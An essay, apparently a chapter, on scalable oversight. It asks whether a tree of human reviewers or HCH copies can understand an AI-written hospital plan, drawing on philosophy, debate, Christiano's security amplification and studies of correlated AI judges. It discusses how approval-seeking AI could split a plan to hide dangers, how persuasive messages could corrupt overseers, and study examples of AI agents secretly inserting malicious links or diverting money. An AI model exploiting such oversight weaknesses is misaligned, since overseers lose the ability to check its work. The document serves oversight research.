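The reliance must be mutual. If the friend with the rope is a bodybuilder who could have managed alone, and the others only pretend to pull, he has a grasp of the rope but the group doesn't. The same goes for a student who does a whole group project while the others watch. In a large laboratory, where most people never deal with each other directly, members can rely on their own team while the teams rely on one another.

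Boyd then compares two car repair shops whose mechanics are equally good. At Dependable Autobody, specialists in engines, brakes and wheels pass each car along and trust one another's work. At Dysfunctional Autobody, the mechanics work on cars in no fixed order and keep rechecking what the others have done. If a car's brakes and alignment together cause an odd noise, both shops might get rid of it, but only Dependable could explain the cause and warn the owner about similar problems. Boyd concludes that only Dependable understands the repair.

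He considers the objection that the group only produces understanding, which somebody else then has, as when a person consults several scientists and comes to understand a complex fact. He replies that no mechanic at Dependable Autobody understands how to fix the whole car, so if the group produced that understanding, only the group can have it. He adds that the group can deal with problems that no one mechanic could, and that customers treat the shop rather than any one employee as the expert. The first reply is weak, because a sceptic can say that the shop produced a repaired car and an explanation of the noise, and that there is no further understanding of the whole for anyone to have.

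Boyd's definition also seems too easy to satisfy. He says himself that the first shop can explain the noise because its mechanics talk to each other, but talking isn't part of either condition. The hospital's reviewers could all recognise that they were contributing to a shared goal that none of them could reach alone. They would then be mutually reliant in his sense, but still nobody would connect the batteries with the five hours. He could answer that the tree fails the first condition because it doesn't represent the link between the two facts. In that case, the tree lacks a way for the electrician's knowledge to reach the nurse, and more trust between them wouldn't supply it. Trust may even do harm in a safety review, where people often catch mistakes through the rechecking that slows down the second shop.

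### Many agents and no group mind

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, use studies of group memory and problem-solving to argue that groups have some of the cognitive capacities that people usually ascribe to individuals. Ludwig (2015), in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, replies that these studies show only that many people can do something together.

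Ludwig's argument depends on what it means to say that a group did something. "We lifted a piano" means that there was one event, the piano going up, and that each of us was an agent of it. It doesn't imply an extra agent made up of all of us. Ludwig says the same of several people who assemble a radio together, each remembering different steps and knowing whom to ask about the rest. Their separate memories and skills, and the way they prompt one another, fully explain how the radio gets built, without any need for a group memory.

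Ludwig also argues that a process can show something about one person without showing it about a group. One person who lifted the piano would be the agent of the lifting, but it doesn't follow that six people who lift it form an agent. Similarly, one person who could answer every question about the hospital's plan would understand it, but a tree that can answer them all may not. He argues that assuming otherwise treats cognition as just inputs and outputs and ignores what happens in between. He accepts that a group could have a mind in principle and denies only that these examples show one.

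One of his cases raises a difficulty for some HCH trees. People crossing a campus lawn follow one another's tracks, and the paths they wear can come close to the shortest network connecting the buildings. Theiner and his colleagues count this as a group solving a problem. Ludwig says that nobody solved anything, because nobody was trying to. A copy deep in an HCH tree may receive a question such as "how long does this battery last?" with no hint of what the answer is for. She is trying to answer that question, but she isn't trying to review a plan, just as the people crossing the lawn aren't trying to find the shortest network.

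### Understanding as the ability to answer

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, takes nearly the opposite approach and defines understanding as having enough of the appropriate abilities. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so people judge understanding by whether someone can explain a thing in different words, recover from a setback, apply it in practice, or say what would happen if things had been different. One correct answer proves little, since a student can memorise it, but nobody can answer a wide enough range of questions by memorising.

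He imagines three groups that take the same careful exam and do equally well:

- In the Composite Class, people chosen at random each add their own answers to one exam paper.
- The Summative Class writes down whatever all or most of its members agree on, and avoids contradicting itself.
- On the Expert Planet, every inhabitant plays the part of one neuron, and together they reproduce the brain and the relevant body parts of a human expert.

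Delarivière asks whether it helps to treat each group as a single agent with beliefs and aims. It doesn't help with the Composite Class, because the class's paper is a patchwork. It does help with the Summative Class, but anyone could make the same predictions by asking what most members think, so talk of the group is only shorthand. The Expert Planet is different because no simple rule links its beliefs to its inhabitants' beliefs, and Delarivière thinks the planet understands the subject. He places real groups somewhere along a scale, but doesn't say whether any of them is far enough along it to understand something as a group.

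The hospital's tree, as it ran, ranks near the bottom of the scale. The chief operating officer said yes because five people said yes, and they said yes because forty others did. A week of argument between the branches might have moved it up, if it had produced an answer that nobody began with and that no simple rule could trace back to individual reviewers. This is uncomfortable for anyone who designs overseers, because on Delarivière's account the case for group understanding gets stronger as the group's answers become harder to trace to its members. An auditor wants answers that are easy to trace, so that she can find the person who made a mistake. A well-documented tree may therefore be a poor candidate for understanding of its own, and most boards should probably prefer that.

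### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against judging understanding by answers comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes back the ones the rules specify. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand Chinese merely by running a program, since the computer has nothing that he lacked in the room.

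According to the "systems reply", the man in Searle's room is only one component, like a part of a brain, and the whole system of man, rulebook and symbols understands Chinese. A defender of the hospital's tree could likewise argue that the whole tree understands the plan, even if no single reviewer does.

Searle replied by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook, does all the matching in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle saw nothing left that could understand it. Critics answer that this doesn't follow, because a man who runs the program in his head might support a second set of thoughts that he can't access, much as a computer can run a program whose contents appear nowhere in its operating system. Searle found this absurd, and neither side has a test that the other accepts.

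The hospital differs from the room because its reviewers know what their words mean. If the chief operating officer memorised all 46 reviews, along with everything the reviewers knew about their parts, she would know about both the four-hour batteries and the five-hour outage. Unlike Searle, she could put them together, and if she did, the understanding would be hers. But she couldn't memorise the nurse's years of experience with the cabinets or the electrician's feel for which tests tend to fail. A working tree can draw on those skills to answer new questions, so Searle's rejoinder has less force against a live group than against a rulebook. It is stronger against a file of answers from a group that can no longer be consulted.

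Delarivière discusses a related objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who thought it absurd that the population of China could have a mind by acting out the workings of a brain. Delarivière replies that a surprising conclusion doesn't refute an argument, and that a critic must say what the relevant difference is between people and neurons. The reply seems fair for the Expert Planet, but it doesn't help with the hospital, where the differences are large and easy to name.

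### A proof by a hundred authors

A large group of mathematicians proved a theorem even though few people, if any, had followed the whole proof. The theorem classifies the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 authors wrote the proof, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in several hundred articles that total more than 10,000 pages.

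Daniel Gorenstein, who had laid out a strategy for the proof in 1972, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. But one large case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on an unfinished, unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre recalled in a 2003 interview that specialists had told him this wasn't a gap, just something that nobody had written up. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved the quasithin case in 2004, in two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon repaired a smaller omission.

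If a community understands a proof only when most contributors do, the community didn't understand this one in 1990, because most contributors knew only their own part and the general plan. By Khalifa and Goldberg's looser standard it comes closer, since a few people, including Gorenstein and Aschbacher, understood the strategy well. But even they could not have explained why the list was complete for quasithin groups, because there was no finished argument for that case. The definition of distributed knowledge doesn't help, because the theorem is true in every possible world and the definition therefore gives the same answer for 1890, 1990 and 2004.

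The case challenges Boyd's idea of reliance most. Group theorists relied on one another in just the way he describes, each assuming that colleagues had done their part, which is partly why the gap lasted twenty years. Boyd can again reply that the group didn't represent all the reasons. But to its members, relying on an unfinished manuscript felt much like relying on a finished proof.

The theorem turned out to be true, so the community's confidence was good evidence even while the proof was incomplete, but mathematicians wanted more than that. In 1994 Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began publishing a new version of the proof, with Gorenstein as a posthumous co-author. It was planned at about 5,000 pages, partly so that people who hadn't lived through the original work could follow it. A later section covers another remedy, having a computer check a proof. Serre's questions also show the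 value of asking about a specific step. People who asked only whether the theorem was proved were told yes, but repeatedly asking what ruled out an unlisted quasithin group would have led to an unfinished manuscript.

### The what-if test

The hospital's board can do the same with its plan. It can't settle whether groups have minds, but it can find out whether the tree is able to use the plan or only to approve it. The test works as follows:

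1. People outside the tree write the questions and keep them secret. Each question changes one thing in the plan and asks what else would have to change. Somebody must be able to check the answer, for example by calculation, by a bench test or by a drill on one ward.
2. The chief operating officer answers every question alone, in writing.
3. She then puts the same questions to the tree. Reviewers may reopen the plan, question one another and talk across branches, within a fixed time. They may not consult the AI system that wrote the plan, because the test would then measure the system's understanding instead of theirs.
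4. The board checks whether the answers are correct, consistent and usable.

Suppose the question is what happens if a power outage lasts five hours. The chief operating officer can't answer it alone, so she asks each middle reviewer what would stop working. The pharmacist passes the question to his leaf reviewers, and the nurse reports that the cabinets lock after four hours and that nurses would then need keys from the pharmacy. The staffing branch reports that 22 wards have such cabinets and that delivering each key takes about ten minutes. One person would need three hours and forty minutes to deliver them all, but two people could finish in under two hours. The tree's combined answer is that if the power isn't back after two hours, two people should start delivering keys.

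The board can check this answer by timing a few deliveries and running one cabinet until its battery dies. It can check consistency by asking about the same fact in another way, such as how long staff can wait before they have to do anything. If the power branch gives a figure of four hours, the tree's answers contradict each other, even if each branch has a sensible reason for its figure. The answer is usable because a night manager could act on it without asking anything further. "Manual fallback procedures apply" might be correct and consistent, but it wouldn't tell her what to do. An answer that takes three weeks would also be useless during an outage.

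Questions about only one part of the plan are too easy, because answering them shows only that the root can find the right leaf. Most questions should involve two or more branches, and some should be about a change to the plan, such as what else would have to move if the new infusion pumps arrived a month late. The board also needs new questions each time, for the reason Delarivière gives about memorised answers.

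The test has a serious limitation, because its questions direct the reviewers to dangers they might not have noticed themselves. Nobody asked about a five-hour outage during the original review, and a tree that easily answers a question about one might never have thought of it. Passing therefore shows that the reviewers can work out the consequences of a change once somebody names it. Planted flaws are a better test of whether they would notice a danger unprompted. The board can also ask only questions whose answers somebody can check, so it learns least about the parts of the plan that are hardest to understand.

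If the chief operating officer passes alone, most of the philosophical dispute no longer matters to the board, because at least one person understands the plan. The views come apart when the tree passes and nobody in it could pass alone:

| View | What the pass shows |
|---|---|
| Most members must understand | The tree can find answers, but it doesn't understand the plan. |
| Khalifa and Goldberg, extended to small groups | It isn't yet appropriate to say that the tree understands. It would be if one reviewer learned enough from the answers to pass alone. |
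| Malfatti | The tree may understand, if the group endorses the plan for good reasons and a group can know how to use a plan that no member can use alone. |
| Boyd | The tree probably understands, if its members rely on one another and it represents the reasons as well as the answers. |
| Delarivière | The tree has the abilities that make up understanding. They belong to the group itself only if no simple rule traces its answers to its members. |
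| Ludwig | These 46 people can answer the questions together. This is no reason to think there is a group mind. |
| Searle | Good answers alone don't show that the tree as a whole understands anything. |

The tree's answers were correct whichever of these views is right, so a board that wants evidence about the plan can use the result. It should trust a tree that passes the test more than one that only approves the plan. A board that wants an informed endorsement still needs a person who can pass alone, unless it accepts that a group can both understand and endorse a plan. The quickest way to get such a person may be to have the chief operating officer watch the tree work through twenty or thirty questions, then test her again with new ones.

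The tree's abilities last only while its members are available. After the review the nurse goes back to her ward and the electrician to his next job, and the hospital is left with 46 short answers and a two-page summary. If the power fails for five hours during the changeover, the hospital will need the reviewers themselves. The board could therefore approve the plan on condition that the reviewers stay on call until the work is finished, and test how quickly they answer a question at three in the morning.

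## Dividing a plan among reviewers

The hospital's electrician knew that the power could stay off for five hours, but he was asked only whether the new switch could carry the load. The problems a tree finds depend on the questions its members receive, and therefore on whoever divides the plan. That person decides where to divide it, what each reviewer may read, and how much to tell each reviewer about the review's purpose.

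### Where to cut

The easiest way to divide a plan is to give each reviewer a piece of the document. The hospital's plan came in 40 parts, so 40 people read one part each. Dividing it this way takes no judgement, but the AI system that wrote the plan also chose where each part began and ended, so it partly decided which facts no reviewer would see together. The hospital could take away that choice by giving each reviewer fifteen consecutive pages instead, but the divisions would then be arbitrary.

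Another way is to divide the plan by question, such as what happens on ward 6 between ten at night and three in the morning while the electricians are at work. A reviewer given that question would need a few pages each from the parts on power, medication and staffing, and would have a good chance of noticing that the four-hour battery won't last through the five-hour outage. But somebody has to know the plan well enough to think of the question and find the pages.

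Either way, one person must be able to judge each piece. The factored cognition hypothesis is the hope that this is always possible. Informally, it says that people can do any thinking task by splitting it repeatedly until a person can do each of the smallest tasks. There are more exact versions for HCH and debate.

For HCH, the hypothesis is that the tree of copies returns the correct answer to every question.

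The version for debate starts from the idea of an explanation. An explanation of a statement s is a list of other statements, s₁ to sₙ, together with the claim that

(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ) implies s.

Explaining each of those statements in the same way, and repeating this for each new statement, produces a tree. The hypothesis is that the correct answer to every question has a tree of this kind in which the judge can verify every statement at the bottom. The judge has to be very confident, so a statement that she thinks is 80% likely doesn't count as verified.

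The debate version only requires a good division to exist, because a skilled debater can supply it and an opponent can attack it. The HCH version requires the people in the tree to find the division themselves. This difference matters when setting up an overseer. Reviewers who divide the plan themselves must do it well without understanding the whole. If an AI system divides it, they avoid that problem, but a system that optimizes for approval may divide the plan so that no reviewer sees the damaging facts together.

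Sceptics about the HCH version doubt that copies who have only an hour each and can't build up new concepts would find good divisions. One reply is that a large enough tree could try enormous numbers of divisions. If every round worked perfectly, about a hundred rounds of the doubling described earlier would imitate a group of 10³⁰ people. That may be a fair answer for the idealised tree, but a hospital with 46 reviewers can't try that many divisions.

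### Programming in ten-minute turns

An early test with people used a chain instead of a tree. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns at mathematical programming problems from the website Project Euler. Under the rules described in *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans), each player had ten minutes with the problem and any notes and code from earlier players, then handed over to someone new to the problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

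The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one wrong line of code was never fixed. A ten-minute turn was too short for players to learn both the problem and the program well enough to find the error. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. They made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans call such tasks self-contained, meaning that a person can solve them without knowing what they are for. Finding a bug was often not self-contained, and checking a plan for danger is more like finding a bug than writing a prime test.

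The relay is still weak evidence against dividing work. The 48 hours averaged 72 minutes per problem, so many problems got little attention, and most players had no practice at the format. Goldhaber thought the relay showed little about the larger question. In 2019 the research organisation Ought, which had helped with the relay, moved on to trees. The next section describes one of its tree experiments, which was on evaluating arguments.

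### What each reviewer may read

Relay players could read everything their predecessors had written, if they had time. People who work on amplification call this kind of reviewer high-bandwidth. A high-bandwidth reviewer has between fifteen minutes and a day, accepts any request in ordinary language, and reads as much of the material as she can. All 46 hospital reviewers are high-bandwidth, even though each received only part of the plan.

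A low-bandwidth reviewer can read only messages from a fixed, finite set. The limit applies to both the question she gets and the answers to her subquestions. She can forward longer material to other reviewers, but she can't open it.

Dividing a plan among reviewers is meant for very large trees of reviewers that check the work of very persuasive AI systems. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. If each member of a large group randomly turns destructive on one day in a million, two of them will rarely do so on the same day, and the rest can contain the damage. But an argument that corrupts one copy of a person will corrupt every copy that reads it. Extra reviewers therefore protect against random lapses but do little against attacks. Christiano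 proposes breaking every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

To judge how simple, he estimated how many messages a team could test. One person who generates a message every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would test about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would test two million. He suspected that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a team could find out whether 100 million (10⁸) random messages included an attack on a careful, well-briefed reviewer. He felt "pretty safe" relying on that many messages to contain no attacks and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, but these were one researcher's guesses, and he didn't know where in between the attacks would start.

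Both limits allow very little text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000² = 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10,000⁷ = 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so it takes roughly 10 words to reach 10⁸ possible messages and 38 to reach 10³⁰. The pharmacist's question to the nurse, "Can nurses still get drugs out of the new cabinets if a ward loses power?", has 15 words. At the same rate, that allows about 10¹² possible messages, 10,000 times the number Christiano felt safe with, and the nurse then read fifteen pages as well.

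A finite set of messages also means that a lookup table could replace the reviewer. Someone could show her every possible message once, record her response to each, and use the table from then on. For 10⁸ messages at Christiano's pace, building the table would take one person 500 years, or a thousand people six months. So anyone who doubts that a huge collection of lookup tables could review a plan should also doubt that low-bandwidth reviewers could.

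The table leaves out skills that a person can use only on the whole of something. In a case Christiano takes from the researcher Wei Dai, a translator has learned French from years of examples and can't explain how she translates. If nobody in the tree may look at a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough division the reviewers may only be able to give advice such as looking the words up in a dictionary. The nurse's feel for ward cabinets would be lost in the same way. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer". He hopes that enough impoverished reviewers could still become arbitrarily capable by learning how to use outside information, including what human experts tell them.

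He has also reported a small test of how far such division can go. Two debaters tried to convince a judge of what a picture showed. One might claim it was a cat because it had pointed ears, then that the ear had two edges meeting at a certain angle, and so on until they disagreed about a single pixel, which the judge could check. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. Three rounds are very few, and a picture is an easier case than a plan because the judge can settle any dispute about a pixel by looking at it.

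### Many reviewers, many chances to go wrong

The case for such severe limits rests on the size of the tree. If each of n reviewers independently has a chance p of falling for something misleading, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. With the hospital's 46 reviewers, the chance is about 0.5%. With 10,000 reviewers it is

1 − (0.9999)¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

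To bring this down to 1%, each of the 10,000 reviewers would have to be a hundred times more reliable, being fooled only once in a million reviews.

Cutting a plan into smaller pieces doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. If the hospital halved every piece, it would need twice as many leaf reviewers, so the risk across the leaves would fall only if each reviewer's risk fell by more than half. That may happen if a misleading argument needs several pages to work, but it won't if one false figure is enough.

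The calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all 10,000 read the same misleading appendix and react in the same way, the chance that any of them is misled is only 1 in 10,000, but if one is misled, they all are. High-bandwidth reviewers can also spread a misleading argument by repeating it in their reports. How much damage one mistaken reviewer can do depends on how the tree combines verdicts. A board with 46 human reviewers can reasonably let them read freely, but a developer who runs a million copies of one AI model as reviewers has much more reason to restrict what they see.

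### Summarising a book nobody has read

Restricted reading causes mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead the reviewers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program with no learned components cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts. They didn't need to read the book, which made each judgement more than 50 times cheaper.

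A chunk from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the researchers gave the model earlier summaries from the same level as background. To test the finished system, they took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads and paid two people to read each one and rate the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people.

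Whole-book summaries also scored well below any of the steps that produced them. During training, people judged each summary only against the text it directly summarized. A summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from the level below would therefore get a good rating, and the mistakes added up from level to level. The pharmacist is in the same position when he judges eight answers without opening the plan.

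The system also failed when the importance or meaning of a passage depended on text elsewhere in the book. It could miss a detail in a mystery that became important only near the end, and it misread a marriage proposal to the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* because the meaning was clear only from the rest of the chapter. A simpler version of the model, trained only to copy human examples, summarised Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* in a few sentences. Two were about a woman called Laura who had breast cancer, and none mentioned his health-care law.

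Later models can take in a whole novel at once, so nobody needs this method for novels now. The difficulty remains for material too large for any single reader. The tree did let a person trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the passage it came from, which a board would want to be able to do.

Between free reading and messages of ten words, there are several arrangements that a board could use. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes some of them:

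- A reviewer can receive a label that stands for a longer text, and either open it or pass it on unread. The pharmacist could attach part 17 to his report in this way, so that the chief operating officer could open it if she had doubts.
- A reviewer can send a follow-up question to someone who has already answered, instead of having to start again with a new person.
- Every question can carry a budget, which limits how many further questions the reviewer may ask and forces her to decide which ones deserve the most effort.
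- Answers can stay open to revision. If one changes, the system marks every answer that relied on it as out of date. When the possible outage grew from two hours to five, the nurse's yes would have come back to her for another look.

Ought also warns that even when no reviewer makes a visible mistake, the tree can fail unnoticed because nobody sees the whole plan. One suggestion is to let a reviewer see the questions above her own, so that she can find out why somebody is asking hers.

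### How the purpose gets lost

Letting reviewers see the questions above theirs conflicts with the argument for low-bandwidth review. That argument works only if each subquestion is simpler than the question it came from, and Christiano's way of defining "simpler" precisely depends on reviewers not knowing the purpose of their subquestions.

He imagines a random process for picking questions and writes μ(Q) for the chance that it picks Q. The complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log μ(Q), so a rarer question is more complex. Half the time, the process picks some question at random and then picks one of its N subquestions. If a subquestion Q′ can arise from questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, its own chance is therefore at least

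(μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than the question Q it came from if μ(Q′) is greater than μ(Q). This is guaranteed when Q makes up less than 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets. With 16 subquestions, that is 1/32, so somebody who sees only the subquestion should have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing what it was for. "When did this happen?" easily meets this condition, because it could belong to a question about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or thousands of other things. Christiano doubted that this was the right definition of complexity, and a subquestion can be simpler for other reasons. But under this approach to safety, reviewers are harder to attack because they don't know why they are being asked.

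Christiano also saw that harmless subquestions can add up to something nobody intended. In his example, one subquestion is what the user wants, and the next is which behaviour is best according to that description. Both seem sensible, but together they select whatever behaviour best fits a rough description of the user's wishes, which no reviewer chose to do. If reviewers in the hospital's tree described the board's wishes as "no interruption to medicines", others might recommend skipping a safety test that would cause an interruption.

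*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a lost purpose. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini broke questions into subtasks, answered each one and stated its confidence. A person also answered each subtask on which the model's confidence was below 80%. The model then combined everything into a final answer. The 59 participants were not chosen for expertise in the subjects. The final test consisted of 122 questions on which the model was unusually unsure. The table shows how many the majority of people answered correctly alone, how many the combined method got right, and how many the model got right without dividing the question.

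| Kind of question | Number | People alone | Divided into subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Understanding a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Puzzles and other reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

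In the deception questions, people read a record of an AI assistant at work and had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious. When the question was divided, all 17 answers were wrong, although the same model got 14 right when it answered the question whole. Random guessing would have produced eight or nine correct answers on average, so poor judgement alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Xu and colleagues read the subtasks and found that the model had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about the conversation. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model wrote ten subtasks about things such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model wrote 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns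 and payment checks. It answered all 14 itself with high confidence, so none went to a person. None of the subtasks in either case was about whether the assistant was doing something it shouldn't.

The participants could see the original question on the same screen. But the form had questions only about the subtasks, and the model wrote the final answer. Telling reviewers the purpose may therefore achieve little unless they can also report concerns outside their own question.

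Division worked better where the subtasks matched the structure of the question. To identify a politician from two events in the same year, a person can look up each event separately and combine the results. With the long stories, subtasks pointed to the relevant passages, and the model answered nearly all of them without human help. The science questions often required someone to consider several constraints at once. On some of them, the model was at least 90% confident in its answer to every subtask but still reached the wrong conclusion, and no later step could catch the error.

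These numbers are small, and they come from one model, one set of instructions for dividing questions, and items chosen because the model was unsure. They show that a purpose can vanish completely, but not how often this would happen elsewhere. Changing the instructions could fix part of the problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, an October 2026 follow-up, required the model to state the overall objective and explain the relevance of each subtask, but how to preserve the objective remains an open question there too.

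### Checking the questions before anyone answers them

A board can look for this failure before the review starts. The hospital's tree has only six lists of subquestions, one from the chief operating officer and one from each middle reviewer, with 45 questions in all. Someone who didn't write them can check each list as follows:

1. For every subquestion, write down an answer that would change the verdict on the question above it. If no answer would, the subquestion isn't doing anything. All the gardening subtasks would fail here, because nothing about weeds could show that the tutor was honest.
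2. Show the complete list to somebody who hasn't seen the question above it, and ask what the reviewers are trying to find out. A single subquestion may conceal the purpose, as Christiano's argument requires, but the list as a whole should reveal it. A reader of the 14 spreadsheet subtasks would probably guess that somebody was checking the accounts, and might never think of a dishonest agent.
3. Suppose that every subquestion gets a favourable answer, and try to describe a plan that is still unsafe. If this is easy, the list needs another question. Dangers that spread across several branches are harder to imagine and need methods of their own.
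4. Make sure that every reviewer can also answer the original question, even if only to say that something in her part made her doubt that patients would be safe. Somebody above her must have to read the reply.

Passing only one of these steps isn't enough. The question of whether the new switch can carry the full load passes the first step, because an answer of no would have changed the power reviewer's verdict. But it fails the third, because a switch that can carry the full load may still stay off for five hours after a failed test. The power reviewer should therefore also ask how long the supply could be off and why, and send the answer to the pharmacist as well as the chief operating officer.

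## Combining the reviewers' verdicts

Suppose the hospital's questions pass all these checks and every answer is favourable. The chief operating officer still has to combine the answers into one verdict. The obvious rule, approving the plan if the reviewers approve every part, can fail because a plan can easily contain a mistake even when each approval is well founded.

### Two hundred good steps

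In 1952 the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface to a textbook for the errors in it. He presumably believed each statement in the book, or he would have changed it. In 1965 the philosopher D. C. Makinson used this apology to pose the preface paradox, in which a careful author has good reason to believe each claim in a book and also to believe that at least one of them is false. Wilder's book did contain errors; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections.

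The same thing happens with a long safety argument. If it has 200 steps, and each is 99% likely to be right independently of the others, the chance that they are all right is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

On average, two steps will be wrong. For the board to be 95% confident in all 200, each step would have to be about 99.97% likely to be right, which allows one mistake in about 3,900 steps.

So someone can reasonably approve every step without being committed to approving the whole plan. Henry Kyburg had reached a similar conclusion in 1961 by considering a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Any particular ticket is 99% likely to lose, but one ticket is certain to win. He therefore rejected the principle that anyone who rationally believes each of two claims must also rationally believe both together.

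*The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox* (Lissia and Sprenger, 2024) shows that rejecting that principle isn't enough, because the paradox returns if people may still reason from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". An author who thinks his book contains an error also thinks that if the last claim is true, one of the others is false. He believes the last claim, so he concludes that one of the others is false. Working backwards through the claims in this way, he has to conclude that the first is false, although he also believes it is true. The pharmacist's step from eight answers to his own verdict has the same form.

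Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, partly restores the rule for joining claims by treating it as "lossy". In terms of probability, the loss has a simple limit, since the chance that at least one step is wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent. If each of the eight answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, and so does the pharmacist's own inference, the chance of a mistake somewhere in his area is at most 9%. For all 46 reviewers, the limit is 46%. Reviewers could report these chances along with their verdicts, so that the chief operating officer would see a limit on the total chance of error instead of five confidently worded lines.

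A mistake doesn't always make a plan unsafe, because some steps back each other up. Nurses lose access to the ward cabinets only if the battery fails and they also can't get the key. If these two failures are independent and each has a 1% chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. The person combining the verdicts therefore needs to know which steps must all be right and which back each other up.

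Requiring approval of every part can also lead to rejecting a good plan. Lissia and Sprenger describe a perfectionist historian whose therapist advises her to leave one mistake in her book. She has good reason to follow the advice, but she also has good reason to get each claim right. The hospital could have the same problem if the electricians had to cut the power to at least one ward. Each ward's reviewer could reasonably object to cutting that ward's power, and if they all did, the tree would reject even the best available plan.

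### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The 13% figure holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If the reviewers were always all right or all wrong together, the chance that all 200 steps were right would be 99%. Correlated errors can therefore make a completely correct review more likely, but they also make second opinions less useful.

Second opinions are a natural way to get each step to 99.97%. Suppose three reviewers check every step and the majority decides. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong with probability

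3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%,

and the chance that all 200 steps are right rises from 13% to 94%. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's mistakes are ones that all three make together. The majority is then wrong about 0.5% of the time, and the chance for the whole argument falls to 36%.

Guessing competitions run by a Dutch casino chain provide some evidence on how far copies of one person would share mistakes. Entrants guessed the number of objects in a large container. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses, including many by people who guessed more than once. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, but the average of even an unlimited number would be only about as accurate as the average of two guesses from different people. Averaging removes a person's random errors but leaves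 their personal bias, and the bias varied about twice as much as the random errors.

Waiting between guesses helped by making them less alike. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once, and about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. The copies in HCH all start from the same moment, so they wouldn't get this benefit. But they wouldn't remember one another's answers, so their answers might vary more than one person's two guesses. Guessing a number isn't much like judging a plan, but the result is a reason to doubt that a thousand copies voting on the same question would do much better than a few strangers.

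For AI reviewers there are more direct measurements. If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent reviewers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This equals n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. As the panel grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4 no panel is equivalent to more than 2.5 independent reviewers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel that checked labels for online shopping.

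| Panel | AI judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, different models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models from different companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and small models together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

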